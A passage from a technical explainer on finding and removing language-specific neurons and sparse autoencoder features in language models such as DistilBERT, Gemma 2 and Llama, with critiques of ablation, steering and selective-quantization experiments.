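The experiment is weaker evidence about removing one particular concept. In DistilBERT, the F1 score for place names fell by 95 percent and the score for all names by 96 percent, so the model lost almost all its ability to label names of any kind. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did much more damage than deleting the chosen ones. Lo and colleagues think this fits their expectations and helps to show that fast recovery is specific to concept neurons. A simpler explanation is that the model recovered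 faster from losing the chosen neurons because that loss did less damage. DistilGPT2 also ended up better than it was before the deletion, so its original training had probably stopped too early, and part of the apparent recovery came from additional training.

The neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most strongly to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, it responded most strongly to "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight epochs, "Bronze" was back among the top five, alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian", so the neuron had combined its old role with a new one. Monitoring only the neurons on the original list would therefore miss a concept that returns in other neurons.

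A retraining test should include a similar model that never had the ability, because any model can learn a language with enough data. If the pruned model needs 200 training steps to regain its old performance in Swahili, and a model trained without Swahili needs 10,000 to reach that level, most of what the original model had learned must still be there. If the pruned model needs 9,000 steps, most of it is gone. Retraining on unrelated text would also be useful. Lo and colleagues retrained on the same labelled names as before, so their results can't show whether a deleted ability would return after ordinary training on something else.

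### Features instead of neurons

Superposition is a reason to doubt that neurons are the right units to remove. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate superposed features by rewriting a vector x from the model as a combination of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at once:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is much longer than x, and the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct x accurately, as x̂, with few non-zero entries in f. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. In one autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B, x has 2,048 numbers and f has about 131,000, of which at most 32 are active for any token.

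In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for language features in the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared ten languages using translations of the same sentences. A feature's score for a language is its average activation in that language minus its average over the other nine. One feature in the tenth layer of Gemma 2 2B averages 16.5 on Chinese, 4.7 on Japanese, 2.5 on Korean and close to zero on most other languages.

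The features respond to context as well as to individual words. When a French or Korean noun followed the beginning of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature became more active on the noun and the French or Korean feature became less active.

Deng and colleagues then ablated the top two features for a language, one layer at a time. Loss rose much more in that language than in the others, but the effect varied greatly between layers. In some layers, ablating two French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects. Perhaps each feature can partly compensate when the other is ablated, which is another reason to test whole groups. The separation between languages was incomplete, since in six layers the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, and ablating it substantially harmed the model's Spanish.

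Their method of ablation may also affect other features. It subtracts everything in x that lies along the feature's direction d, scaled to length 1:

x ← x − (d · x) d

If two neurons represent three features, the features' directions must overlap. When the first feature lies along the first neuron, ablating its direction does the same harm to the other two features as zeroing that neuron. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of features overlap far less, but the features for related languages might still overlap. Subtracting only the feature's own contribution, its activation times its direction, would avoid harming the other features.

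Deng and colleagues also used the features for steering. They added the difference between two languages' average residual streams, but only at tokens where features for the unwanted language were active. They compared this method, applied in three layers, with adding the difference at every token in one layer. Using the features produced the desired language more often in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, and did less harm to text in other languages in 25. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of continuations in Spanish rose from 85.7 to 97.0 percent, but the share in Thai fell from 88.4 to 78.0 percent.

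*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* compares autoencoder features with neurons more directly, because it tests both in Llama 3.2 1B on the same text. Its method, SAE-LAPE, applies LAPE to the features of autoencoders trained on the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. Among about two million features, it found 540 specific to one of 15 languages. Each is active on more than 10 percent of tokens in its language and less than half as often in any other language.

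Suppressing a language's features raised perplexity mainly in that language. Suppressing LAPE neurons with the same scaling factor had weaker effects that spread more to other languages. This result favours features, but the same factor may not make the two interventions equally strong, because it multiplies a different maximum activation for each unit. A fairer comparison would adjust both interventions until they did equal damage to the target language, then compare the damage to other languages. The features were also selective only when suppressed. Raising them did little to their own language but could severely disrupt the others.

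The features' advantage over neurons may depend on the model. When the study used features to identify the language of a text, those from Llama 3.2 1B did almost as well as fastText, while that model's neurons did poorly. In Gemma 2, features and neurons performed about equally well overall.

Even the selected features can respond to more than one language. One "Turkish" feature also responds to verb endings in Romance languages, and one "Japanese" feature responds strongly to parts of Bulgarian words. Others combine language with content, such as two Korean features for King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. Suppressing these might make the model worse at Korean history as well as at writing Korean. Asking questions about Korean history in English would help check this.

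Features are promising units for removing a language, but these experiments show only that changing them harms or alters the output. Researchers make these changes while the model runs, so anyone with the weights can run it without them. To show that a language has been removed, researchers would have to build the changes into the weights and then run all four tests.

### Using language neurons for compression

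If some neurons serve only one language, a developer might delete them, or store their weights at lower precision, for users who don't need that language. Deletion alone would save little space. In Mistral-7B, for example, the 9,175 Chinese neurons account for about 113 million weights, or 1.6 percent of the model.

Armstrong and colleagues looked at quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. A common four-bit method divides the weights into groups of 128 and chooses a separate scale for each group. The team wanted to quantize only the groups with no domain-specific neurons, or only the groups made up entirely of them. In all three of their models, no group met either condition, because the neurons for the four domains are too closely mixed with the others. Selective quantization therefore left every weight unchanged.

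Probability explains most of this. Armstrong and colleagues report that 12 to 21 percent of neurons counted as domain-specific in this test. If 13 percent are domain-specific and they are evenly spread, the chance that a group of 128 neurons contains none of them is 0.87¹²⁸, or about one in 55 million. Protecting a single language would be easier. If only 2 percent of neurons mattered for that language, about 7.5 percent of groups would contain none of them, and that share would be higher if the neurons clustered in a few layers.

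Reordering the neurons could solve the problem. A feed-forward block adds up its neurons' contributions, so their order makes no difference as long as each neuron's weights move together. A layer of Mistral-7B has 14,336 neurons, or 112 groups. If 15 percent were domain-specific, placing them next to each other would confine them to 17 groups and leave 95 free. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reordering for future work, along with choosing each neuron's precision separately. The benefit at four bits would probably be small, because quantizing all the groups raised the loss by only 0.028 to 0.081 nats, and no language was consistently affected more than the others. Selective quantization might be more useful at two or three bits, which are less precise.
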